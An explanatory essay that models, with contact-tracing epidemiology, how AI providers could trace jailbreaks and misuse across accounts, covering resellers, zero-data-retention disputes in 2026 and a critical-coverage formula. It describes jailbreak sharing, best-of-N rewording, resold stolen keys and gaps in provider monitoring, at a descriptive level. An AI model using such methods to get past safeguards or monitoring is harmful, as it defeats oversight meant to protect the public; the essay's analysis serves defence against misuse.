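# How much of an AI provider's user base must be monitored before tracing can contain the spread of misuse

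## What it means to trace misuse from one account to the next

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, ban accounts that use the models for fraud, hacking and other purposes their terms forbid. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Investigators also look for other accounts connected with the ones they ban. Health officials similarly trace the people an infected patient has met, and epidemiologists have worked out how thorough this tracing must be before an outbreak dies out. An AI provider may likewise need to be able to monitor some minimum share of its users before misuse stops spreading, but whether such a threshold exists depends on how well the comparison with disease holds.

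People trade jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, in chat groups and on websites. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected them from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, by the security firm ZeroFox, found offers of jailbreaks for 2026 Claude models in a Telegram channel. Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak in a chat group, and twelve accounts use it over the next few days. The provider notices one of them. What would it have to see to find the other eleven?

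The provider normally can't see the chat group, which is on someone else's service. Its own evidence consists of the prompts it received, the answers it sent, and each customer's login, payment and network details. If it still holds the prompts, which depends on the customer's contract, it can search for the same text in other accounts. If users have reworded the jailbreak, it can look for accounts that share a payment card or network address with the one it noticed, but twelve strangers in a chat group will probably share neither.

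### Who stands behind an account

An account is a login or key that a provider uses to identify a customer. A provider's deployment base is all the accounts and traffic that reach its model by any route. Neither the number of accounts nor the size of the deployment base is a count of people.

Suppose eight of the twelve accounts are ordinary subscriptions with one person each. Two more are developer accounts held by companies that have built apps on the model. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which is the channel for programs rather than people typing. The provider sees the company, but the person who pasted in the jailbreak is one of the company's own users, perhaps one of thousands.

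OpenAI's safety identifier is a scrambled string that a developer attaches to each request to stand for one end user. *Safety best practices* recommends these strings but doesn't require them. *Safety checks* explains that if a developer supplies one, OpenAI can block that user alone. Without one, the whole organisation is at risk of losing access, and for cybersecurity models such as GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may suspend everyone behind the account. Blocked users could return by opening a new account, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. Each developer also makes up its own strings, so a person who uses two apps may well appear as two unrelated users.

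The eleventh account reaches the model through a cloud platform. Microsoft, for example, signs up customers and sells them access to OpenAI's models as the Azure OpenAI Service. Other intermediaries include the web company Vercel, which runs a gateway that forwards requests to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an app can pass per-user strings through the gateway.

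The twelfth belongs to a reseller, who buys or steals access and sells it on. Anthropic found a real case while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the account behind the application was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. The reseller can read all of this traffic, as ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* points out, while the provider has only one login to trace. One reseller network can also run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms.

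### Tracing forward and tracing backward

Officials used contact tracing against bubonic plague in the seventeenth century and, in organised form, against syphilis early in the twentieth, according to the review *Contact tracing strategies for infectious diseases*. Health workers start with a known patient and identify the people who may have caught the disease, then test them, monitor them or ask them to stay apart from others until the danger has passed.

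Tracing depends on who counts as a contact. WHO's contact tracing guideline (2024) defines a contact as an exposure that makes transmission likely, and the details vary with the disease. For Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, touching a patient's clothes or sheets counted. British measles guidance includes anyone who has spent more than fifteen minutes in the same small room. A narrow definition misses some infected people, while a broad one puts many healthy people under monitoring. An AI provider faces the same choice. It could use a narrow definition and link accounts that sent the same jailbreak text, or a broad one and link accounts that used the same network address, which can include a whole office.

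Forward tracing looks for people whom a known patient may have infected. Backward tracing looks for the person or event that infected the patient, then traces forward from there. WHO's guideline treats contact tracing as forward by nature, but backward tracing can find many more cases. When a few people cause most of the infections, a patient picked at random probably caught the disease from one of those few. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, calculated that for COVID-19 the source found this way would typically have infected three to ten times as many people as a randomly chosen case.

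Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*, asked infected students in Belgium about their contacts going back seven days before symptoms or diagnosis instead of the usual two. They found 42% more cases among the students' direct contacts. But the extra cases were on average 1.8 days further into their infection when tracing reached them, so more of their onward transmission had already happened.

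In the chat-group example, the direction of tracing matters a lot. The account that the provider noticed may not have passed the jailbreak to anyone, in which case tracing forward from it finds nothing. The other eleven accounts are what epidemiologists would call its siblings, because they all got the jailbreak from the same post. To reach them, the provider would have to trace back to the person who posted it, who may not even be a customer, and then forward to everyone who read the post.

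For a provider, tracing means starting from an account known to have taken up the misuse, finding the accounts connected with it, and acting on those. Providers already do this in some form. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps as detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, identifying who is behind it where possible, and banning the accounts involved. OpenAI reports its bans by groups of related accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, includes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI linked to a Russian content farm.

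### When an outbreak dies out

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody does anything to stop the spread. The review *Infectious Disease Modeling* uses the textbook definition, which also assumes that everyone else can still catch the disease. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then twenty-seven. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average with countermeasures in place, which here means tracing.

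An outbreak grows if R, the average number of new cases each case causes, stays above 1, and dies out if R stays below 1. Dying out can take time. At an R of 0.8, a hundred cases lead to eighty, then sixty-four, and to about four hundred further cases in all before the chain ends. Tracing therefore only has to catch enough cases, early enough, to bring R below 1. Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021), in *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, show that isolation controls an outbreak only if the share of transmission that happens before it is smaller than one divided by R0. For an R0 of 3, less than a third of transmission must happen before cases are isolated. In their model, tracing could control COVID-19 only with almost perfect speed and coverage, unless other measures also cut transmission.

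Scarabel and colleagues use "coverage" for the fraction of a patient's contacts that tracers reach. A provider cannot see into some accounts at all, so here coverage means the share of accounts it can observe well enough to trace from and to. The critical coverage is the level at which R equals 1.

No single R0 can describe jailbreaks in general. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that even a disease's R0 depends on how people behave, their surroundings and the model used to estimate it, so it is not a biological constant. The same jailbreak will surely spread differently from a group of twenty friends than from a website with thousands of visitors.

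Nobody appears to have published a measurement of critical coverage for AI misuse. The closest work concerns AI agents that affect one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) leaves R0 to be estimated for each deployment, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports transmission among simulated agents rather than a provider's customers.

### Content, techniques and access

"Misuse spreads" can mean at least three things, and the vocabulary of epidemics fits some of them better than others. Harmful content can spread, such as a faked intimate image. Jailbreak techniques can also spread, as can access, through shared keys and resold accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes all three in a network it calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' login credentials that had leaked onto the public internet,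 used them to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with detailed instructions for making sexual images of celebrities.

| | Harmful content | Jailbreak technique | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Someone receives the content and passes it on | An account uses the jailbreak | Someone obtains a working key or login that belongs to another |
| Contact | Seeing a post or message | Reading the jailbreak or receiving it from someone | A sale, a gift or a theft |
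| Recovery | No clear counterpart | The account gives the jailbreak up, or the jailbreak stops working | The key stops working, though the buyer can get another |
| Quarantine | The site that hosts the content hides or removes it | The provider suspends or restricts the account | The provider freezes the key |

Content fits worst. Once an image exists, people can forward it without any AI account, so most of its spread takes place where the AI provider has no users to trace and nothing to switch off. The provider can find the account that made the image, and perhaps others that made similar ones. After that the problem belongs mainly to social networks and messaging services. (Microsoft left both the images and the prompts out of its court filings, so that the lawsuit would not spread them further.)

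Techniques such as jailbreaks fit the comparison with disease better, but not perfectly. People choose whether to use a jailbreak, and a reader with no use for it will ignore it, so the number of accounts that could become cases is smaller than the user base and hard to know. A more serious difference is that isolating a patient stops the patient from infecting others, whereas suspending an account only stops its holder from using the model. The holder can still post the jailbreak in a chat group. Recovery also doesn't bring immunity, because someone who has stopped using a jailbreak still knows it.

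When misuse spreads through a resold key, the provider can freeze the original and cut off all the buyers at once, without finding them one by one, because every copy depends on it. No health authority can stop an infection this way. But the account that appears to be misusing the service may belong to a victim. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and that use appeared in the provider's records under the robbed company's account.

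### The comparison as an argument

The argument from epidemiology concludes that AI misuse has a critical coverage, which could be calculated from R0 and the quality of the tracing. The argument depends on five premises.

1. Misuse passes between accounts along contacts. If people mostly invent their own jailbreaks, or find them through a search engine, then one case tells the provider very little about where the next will be.

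2. The provider can find those contacts. Investigators at Anthropic have connected accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, details attached to requests, and coordinated timing. Evidence of this sort is good at showing that one operator runs many accounts. It is much weaker at showing that one user passed a jailbreak to another, and the epidemic models need the second kind of link.

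3. Whether an account is covered is unrelated to whether it misuses the model. The simplest calculations treat coverage as if a lottery had assigned it. There is already reason for doubt: Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers, some of them working on dangerous viruses, that hid its content behind a zero data retention (ZDR) service, one under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them.

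4. Stopping a traced account stops its operator. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected with that same platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under fresh identities.

5. Protection works account by account. Coverage matters so much in an epidemic because health workers have to reach people separately. A provider can also change the model or its filters so that a known jailbreak fails for everybody, including users it has never been able to observe. Where the other premises fail, tracing usually gets harder. If this one fails, the provider may need far less coverage than the epidemic models suggest, since a single detected case could be enough to protect all the rest.

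## What counts as coverage, and how much providers have

Contact tracers count people, but an AI provider would have to decide what to count before stating its coverage. Depending on that choice, the same provider could report nearly full coverage or almost none.

A hypothetical provider has 1,000 accounts. Ordinary subscriptions with one person each make up 990 of them and together send 40% of the traffic. The other ten belong to developers, each of whom serves 1,000 people and sends 6% of the traffic. Five of the developers have zero data retention (ZDR), so the provider keeps none of their prompts or outputs. Of the other five, two attach an identifier for each end user to their requests and three don't.

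| What the provider counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts whose content it stores | 995 of 1,000 | 99.5% |
| Traffic it stores | 40% + 5 × 6% | 70% |
| People whose content it stores | 5,990 of 10,990 | 55% |
| People whose content it stores and whom it can tell apart | 2,990 of 10,990 | 27% |
| Contacts between two such people, if people meet at random | 27% × 27% | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but real services have all of these features.

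Counting accounts undercounts users when one login serves many people. The relay that Anthropic found behind a grant application for orthopoxvirus research had more than a dozen unrelated customers, but it counts as one account, fully covered if Anthropic stores its messages. Banning it cuts off all the customers at once, but Anthropic can't easily tell which of them took up a jailbreak, whether one taught it to another, or where each went after the ban. Counting accounts can also overstate the number of operators. A reseller network with 20,000 accounts adds 20,000 to the total, though there may be only one operator to find.

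Traffic is a fairer measure of how much of the service a provider can see, but a provider that stored 99% of its traffic could still miss the account that mattered, because a jailbreak may be a single short prompt while a company's coding software may send text all day. A provider may also see only some of a customer's traffic, because storage rules may depend on the model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is a cloud service that sells access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a Bedrock customer who uses Claude Fable 5 must let AWS share that traffic with Anthropic, while the same customer's traffic to Claude Opus 4.8 stays with AWS. If a safety filter declines a Fable 5 request and Opus 4.8 answers instead, Anthropic gets no copy of that answer.

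Tracing requires records for both the known case and the account connected with it. If a share c of accounts is covered, and coverage is independent of who is in contact with whom, the provider has records for both accounts in only c² of contacts. That is 64% of contacts at 80% coverage, and 25% at 50%. If a subscriber learns a jailbreak from a friend whose employer has zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has a full record of the subscriber's use but none of the friend's. Even when the provider has records for both accounts, it may not have seen the contact between them, since the jailbreak probably passed through a chat group outside its view.

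The length of the stored history matters most for backward tracing, because the source's record is the oldest. Suppose somebody tries a new jailbreak on 1 March and posts it, another account picks it up on 20 March, and the provider notices that second account on 5 April. If the provider deletes content after 30 days, the record of the original use disappeared on 31 March. However, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if automated systems have flagged it, even from ZDR customers, according to its *API and data retention*. So the history can be long for exchanges that looked suspicious at the time, but it is short or missing for the rest, and tracing is mostly meant to find accounts that nobody has flagged yet.

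The remaining problem is identifying the person behind a developer's account. OpenAI offers optional safety identifiers for this. Anthropic offers user profiles, which let a developer send it information about end customers without sending their prompts, and it keeps each profile until the developer deletes it. Both depend on the developer's cooperation, so they work for an honest software company but probably not for a reseller with something to hide.

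Epidemic models assume individuals who can each catch a disease, pass it on and be isolated. To fit those models, an account should count as covered only if the provider can search its past exchanges, compare them with other accounts' exchanges and tell apart any people who share the account. Even by this standard, the imaginary provider covers 99.2% of its accounts, because the subscriptions far outnumber the ten developers. The share of accounts is a good value for c only where each account has about one person behind it. Otherwise, it will tend to overstate what tracing can reach.

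### Why a filter on every exchange is not tracing

A real-time classifier is an automatic filter that judges each exchange as it happens and needs no stored history. Anthropic applies these classifiers to all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic under ZDR, according to its *Covered Models*. Coverage on these models is therefore about 100% for detecting single bad exchanges, but tracing needs more than real-time classifiers.

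A classifier judges one exchange at a time. Tracing starts from a known case and searches exchanges from other days and other accounts for ones that resemble it or come from a connected source, which is impossible if the provider discards each exchange after classifying it. The provider also may not know what to search for until after the misuse has happened. In the example of the twelve accounts that used a jailbreak from a chat group, it learned this only when it noticed one of them. The others may have used the jailbreak days earlier, when the classifier had no basis for flagging it. A jailbreak that works has often already got past the classifier, so tracing would mainly add accounts that the classifier missed.

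OpenAI and Anthropic now argue that monitoring single exchanges isn't enough. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example that appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary security researcher, but together they may point to an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody rewords the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't detect this repetition.

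Classifiers do leave something behind. Anthropic keeps their results even for customers under ZDR, so it could notice, for instance, that five such accounts set off the same kind of alert on the same day. That is a thin sort of history, and accounts that used the jailbreak without setting off an alert are missing from it. In the terms of the epidemic models, a good classifier raises the detection share q, the share of cases that the provider finds without help from tracing. It does little for c. (Teaching the classifier to block a known jailbreak doesn't reveal who used it before, either.)

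### The dispute over stored data in 2026

By default, OpenAI keeps the content of API requests in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Business customers can apply to have their content excluded from these logs, under zero data retention (ZDR) or a looser arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Anthropic also offered ZDR to approved customers. On Bedrock, the developers of most models never receive customers' prompts.

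On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The list started with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November it included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models. Consumer subscribers saw no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with ZDR had to turn on storage in at least one workspace (a separate section of a customer's account) or do without the models. Their other workspaces, and their use of other Claude models, could stay under ZDR.

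For customers who buy directly from Anthropic, the June rule made tracing between organisations possible in principle, because Anthropic itself held all their recent exchanges. It is less clear whether this is possible for cloud customers. In June, AWS told Bedrock users that it would share their prompts and outputs for the two models with Anthropic, to be stored for up to 30 days. Anthropic, however, says that Bedrock customers' stored data stays in AWS and Google Cloud customers' stays with Google. These statements could both be accurate if Anthropic's systems read the data where it is. In these statements, neither company explains whether Anthropic can search a Bedrock customer's history together with a direct customer's, which it would need to do to trace a jailbreak that had passed from one to the other.

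In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and that it could lose business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under PSP, the customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can choose to share the content to appeal or help an investigation.

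One reason OpenAI gives for the new system is that bad actors coordinate across accounts, but it does not say in its announcement whether "related interactions" can belong to different customers. If employees of two companies started using the same jailbreak, the automated system could detect this only by reading both companies' storage in one process, or by keeping something derived from each prompt where it could compare them. Category and severity alone would not be enough, because many unrelated customers could have a severe cybersecurity alert in the same week.

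Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly said in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia thought the two companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case itself and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

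That difference shrank within two weeks. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff review them, so nobody at Anthropic has to. Each feature is optional.

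This design is sensible for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and its security team can find out whether an employee really made the requests. It is much less useful for tracing misuse from one customer to another. Anthropic describes alerts that go to the customer and does not say whether Anthropic itself receives even a category and severity, as OpenAI does. If it doesn't, a case that the system finds inside one company can't start a search anywhere else. The announcement says stored data must allow comparison "across time and accounts", but a system that compared accounts only within a single customer could still fit that description, since a large company may have thousands of employees with their own accounts.

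EFS was not ready in September, so in the meantime Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for their own internal applications. For those customers, the searchable history fell from 30 days to almost nothing apart from flagged content and classifier results. Certain products built on Claude may also pass the temporary ZDR on to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. That puts one more company between Anthropic and the user, and Anthropic has no stored prompts to compensate for the added distance. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

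By late November, PSP had gone from a preview to a documented option. OpenAI listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among its data controls, with a setup guide, and referred customers to an appendix of the technical white paper it had promised for September. It also reserved the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers. It can then store their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it. Another control, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep exchanges that its classifiers flag and let staff read them, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Safety Retention would help with tracing, but OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand. A dishonest customer would therefore know that observation was about to start, and OpenAI would have no record of what came before.

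EFS was further behind, or at least less visible. On 24 November Anthropic still described a phased rollout starting in the autumn, and on 25 November its API documentation listed only ZDR and a separate arrangement for American health data. An undated version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds EFS as a third option that Anthropic "now offers" and renames ZDR "Legacy ZDR". Some customers can therefore probably use EFS already.

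### The case against keeping the data

Anyone who stores prompts may have to hand them to a court, or may lose them to a hacker or a dishonest employee. A court can also override a scheduled deletion. The newsletter writer meshintelligence recalls in *Who Reads Your Prompts* that in 2025 an American magistrate ordered OpenAI to preserve every consumer chat and every API call not under ZDR for four and a half months, in the New York Times's lawsuit against the company. Customers who had counted on deletion after 30 days did not get it. The order had no effect on customers with ZDR because OpenAI had no stored prompts of theirs to preserve, which is a good practical argument for ZDR.

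European companies may also find it hard to approve storage by the provider under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or under the rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Some of the businesses that Anthropic consulted handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read. Others would have had to rewrite contracts and tell all their customers that a new company would hold their data. In June, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that the 30-day rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out for the new models.

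Anthropic replied partly by pointing to limits on its own staff. By default, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, and it has promised not to train models on business data without permission. These measures deal fairly well with the fear that curious employees will read conversations, but they can't do much about a court order, as Anthropic acknowledges by making an exception for legal requirements.

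The other part of the reply is that some attacks can't be detected without a history. This is convincing, but it supports a narrower rule than the original one. An automated system could catch best-of-N jailbreaking, or the two suspicious conversations in Houze's example, by checking one customer's traffic over time, using logs held by that customer. Only misuse spread over several customers, such as a coordinated espionage campaign, requires a search across all of them. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced these systems, neither said how many attacks stored logs had exposed that real-time classifiers had missed, so it is hard to say how much safety the companies gave up by leaving the logs with their customers.

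Customer-held logs don't remove the privacy problem either, because the prompts still exist and a court could presumably demand them from the customer. Customers also have to trust that the provider's automated systems report only what the provider has promised. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes technical guarantees for this in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's operator while a program works on it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Appeals are a particular problem for tracing because, if a system links two customers by mistake, neither may be able to see the other's half of the evidence.

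### The missing figure

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of its traffic or accounts is under ZDR, so their coverage is unknown by any of the measures above.

Consumer plans are not eligible for ZDR at either company. If most accounts are consumer accounts, as seems likely, then the companies store content for most of their accounts. They may store a smaller share of traffic, because large customers could send a great deal of it through very few accounts. Anthropic worked on EFS with more than 100 customers, and its conversations included a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest American companies by revenue) and every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Not all of these companies necessarily had ZDR, but Anthropic designed EFS for customers like them.

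CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" extends to metadata, telemetry and safety signals, because a provider can promise not to keep prompts from ZDR accounts and still hold other records about them. OpenAI, for example, treats account details, billing information and usage statistics as a separate category from customer content. With such records, a provider may discover that two ZDR accounts have the same owner. It could not discover that two strangers had sent the same jailbreak, so its coverage of ZDR accounts is close to zero for that kind of link.

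## The coverage threshold in the simplest model

A provider that knows its exact coverage still has to work out whether it is enough. Contact-tracing apps raised the same question during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two phones can record a contact only if both run the app, just as a provider can trace misuse from one account to another only if it can observe both. In *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing*, Rizi, Faqeeh and colleagues (2022) calculated what share of a population must use such an app for an epidemic to die out. Their calculation applies to AI misuse if we treat covered accounts as app users and taking up a jailbreak as catching the disease.

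The simplest version of the model makes strong assumptions, most of which favour the provider. Accounts mix at random, so covered accounts are no more likely to have contact with each other than with anyone else. All accounts pass jailbreaks on at about the same rate, which leaves out hubs. The provider notices every covered account that takes up the jailbreak and sees every contact between two covered accounts. It stops each case it traces before the jailbreak spreads any further from that account.

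### Counting cases by generation

If half of all accounts are covered, a quarter of contacts are between two covered accounts. *The impact of digital contact tracing on the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Pollmann, Schönert and colleagues, 2021) warns that the common shortcut of reducing transmission by that same quarter, which would turn an R0 of 2 into an R of 1.5, is only roughly right, and only when the share of traceable contacts is small. Tracing removes covered cases, so the cases that remain are disproportionately uncovered, and the provider can't trace anything from those.

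For example, with an R0 of 2 and 50% coverage, each case passes the jailbreak to two accounts, on average one covered and one uncovered. If the original case is uncovered, the provider can't trace its contacts, and both spread the jailbreak further. If the original case is covered, the provider traces and stops the covered contact, and only the uncovered one spreads the jailbreak further.

Starting from one uncovered case, the number of active cases (those still able to pass the jailbreak on) goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. These are Fibonacci numbers, and each is eventually about 1.62 times the one before, so R is 1.62, noticeably higher than 1.5. Once growth settles at this rate, uncovered accounts make up 62% of the active cases, although they are only half of all accounts.

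The same bookkeeping works for any coverage c and any R0. This two-by-two matrix gives the average number of new active cases that one active case produces:

| New active cases | From an uncovered case | From a covered case |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | R0(1 − c) | R0(1 − c) |
| Covered | R0c | 0 |

Without tracing, the bottom right entry would be R0c. Tracing makes it zero and changes nothing else.

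Let U be the number of uncovered active cases and C the number of covered ones. After a few generations the ratio of U to C settles down, and both numbers then grow or shrink by the same factor each time. This factor is R. Mathematicians call it the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it satisfies two equations:

R × U = R0(1 − c)(U + C)

R × C = R0 × c × U

The second equation gives C in terms of U. Putting that into the first, and cancelling U, leaves

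R² = R0(1 − c)R + R0²c(1 − c)

At the threshold R is 1, so

1 = R0(1 − c) + R0²c(1 − c)

The first term on the right-hand side is the number of uncovered accounts that an uncovered case reaches directly. The second is the number it reaches through one covered account. A chain can't pass through two covered accounts in a row, because tracing stops the second one. The outbreak dies out if the two terms add up to less than 1.

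Solving for c gives the critical coverage:

c* = [(R0 − 1) + √((R0 − 1)(R0 + 3))] / (2R0)

Rizi and colleagues give the same formula for random mixing. *A message-passing approach to epidemic tracing and mitigation with apps* (Bianconi, Sun and colleagues, 2020) independently derives an equivalent threshold by following infection along each link of a network. In its model, app users can infect others only if they caught the disease from somebody without the app.

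### How steep the curve is

The critical coverage is 67% for an R0 of 1.5, 81% for an R0 of 2, and 91% for an R0 of 3. These R0 values are illustrative and are not estimates for any real jailbreak.

The next table shows the effect of rising coverage when R0 is 2. The last column gives the average number of active cases after ten generations, starting from a single uncovered case.

| Coverage | R | Active cases after ten generations |
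|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 25% | 1.90 | 626 |
| 50% | 1.62 | 144 |
| 75% | 1.15 | 6 |
| 81% | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.06 |

Raising coverage from 0% to 50% lowers R by only 0.38, while raising it from 50% to 90% lowers R by 0.91. The last few uncovered accounts have a large effect because they keep restarting chains that tracing would otherwise have ended. At the threshold, uncovered accounts are 19% of all accounts but 38% of active cases.

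A provider can probably estimate its own coverage more easily than R0, so it may prefer to use the formula in reverse, to find the highest R0 it can contain. With 50% coverage, perfect tracing can contain a jailbreak whose R0 is at most 1.24. With 80% the limit is 1.95, and with 90% it is 2.82.

By this formula, the largest R0 a provider can contain depends heavily on whether it counts accounts or people. The imaginary provider with 1,000 accounts covered 99.2% of them, which would be enough for any R0 up to about 10.7. But it could both tell apart and store content from only 27% of the people behind those accounts. If people are the right unit, the limit falls to about 1.07, and almost any jailbreak that spreads at all would exceed it.

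### When tracing sometimes fails

Let s be tracing success, the chance that a traced case is stopped before it passes the jailbreak on. The zero in the matrix then becomes R0c(1 − s), because some traced accounts stay active. The same steps as before give

c* = [(R0 − 1) + √((R0 − 1)(R0 − 1 + 4/s))] / (2R0)

| R0 | Critical coverage, s = 100% | s = 80% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 72% | 85% |
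| 2 | 81% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | 96% | No coverage is enough |

If every account is covered, R is R0(1 − s). So if s is below 1 − 1/R0, no amount of coverage can bring R down to 1. Tracing has to succeed at least a third of the time for an R0 of 1.5, half the time for an R0 of 2, and two-thirds of the time for an R0 of 3. Scarabel and colleagues found the same limit for isolating patients.

Above that minimum, coverage matters more than success. With an R0 of 2, full coverage and 80% success give an R of 0.40. With 80% coverage and perfect success, R is 1.02, so the outbreak grows very slowly. The provider can trace neither to nor from an uncovered account. A failed trace loses only one link, and the provider can still try to trace that account's own contacts. Rizi and colleagues also found in their simulations that the share of people using the app mattered more than how reliably it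 led to quarantine, though both had to be fairly high.

For jailbreaks, s could easily be too low for tracing to contain the spread. Suppose a third of traced users have already shared the jailbreak by the time the provider suspends them, and a third of the others share it afterwards. Then s is about 44%. For a jailbreak with an R0 of 2, R would be 1.11 even if the provider could observe every account.

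### Why the threshold is not a cliff

With an R0 of 2 and perfect tracing, R is 1.02 at 80% coverage and 0.97 at 82%. A hundred active cases therefore lead to 102 new cases at 80% coverage and 97 at 82%. The provider would have trouble telling these outbreaks apart for quite a while, although the one at 82% will eventually die out and the one at 80% probably won't.

Coverage far below the threshold is still useful. At 25% coverage, R is only 5% lower than with no tracing, but the reduction compounds with each generation, so after ten generations there are 39% fewer active cases. That may give the provider time to address the jailbreak in another way, such as blocking it for everybody.

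Partial coverage also makes an outbreak more likely to die out by luck while it is still small. If chance alone decides how many accounts each case reaches, a jailbreak with an R0 of 2 dies out early about 20% of the time without tracing and about 40% of the time at 50% coverage.

Above the threshold, however, tracing does more to prevent large outbreaks than to shrink the ones that happen. In one set of simulations by Rizi and colleagues, 80% of people had the app and a single infected person had about a 50% chance of starting an epidemic. When an epidemic started, it reached about 80% of the population. Tracing in this model keeps contacts from infecting others but doesn't prevent their own infection. Similarly, an account that the provider traces and bans has already used the jailbreak, and for some kinds of misuse the user may have wanted only one successful answer.

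### Where the 60% figure came from

During the pandemic, many people believed that a contact-tracing app was useless unless 60% of the population used it. The number came from researchers at the University of Oxford. In *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (2020), Hinch, Probert and colleagues simulated a city of one million people for NHSX, the British government's digital health unit. The app could suppress the simulated epidemic if 80% of smartphone users, or 56% of the population, had it.

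Christophe Fraser, the senior author, rounded this up to about 60% in the Big Data Institute's press release, and added that lower use would still reduce cases and deaths. News reports often left out that caveat. Andrea Stewart, a spokeswoman for the team, complained to MIT Technology Review about reports that the app worked only at 60%, and Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) repeated the correction. According to Quartz's *Global contact tracing app downloads lag behind effective levels*, the researchers also told reporters that apps could reduce the spread if as little as 15% of the population used them.

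Some of the corrections went too far. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps*, a sceptical review of the early evidence, denies that the study ever claimed a 60% threshold. Fraser did claim that 60% was the threshold for stopping the epidemic, but he didn't claim that the app would be useless below it.

Fraser had expected very little from low uptake because an app used by 10% of people can detect only 1% of contacts, as he explains in an interview excerpted in jmason.ie's *Links for 2020-06-06* (2020). The benefits in the simulations were much larger. Hinch and colleagues found that deaths fell roughly in a straight line as uptake rose, and they attribute this to two curves that bend in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. The share of contacts that the app detects grows with the square of uptake, so it rises slowly at first, and the size of an epidemic doesn't fall in proportion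 to R.

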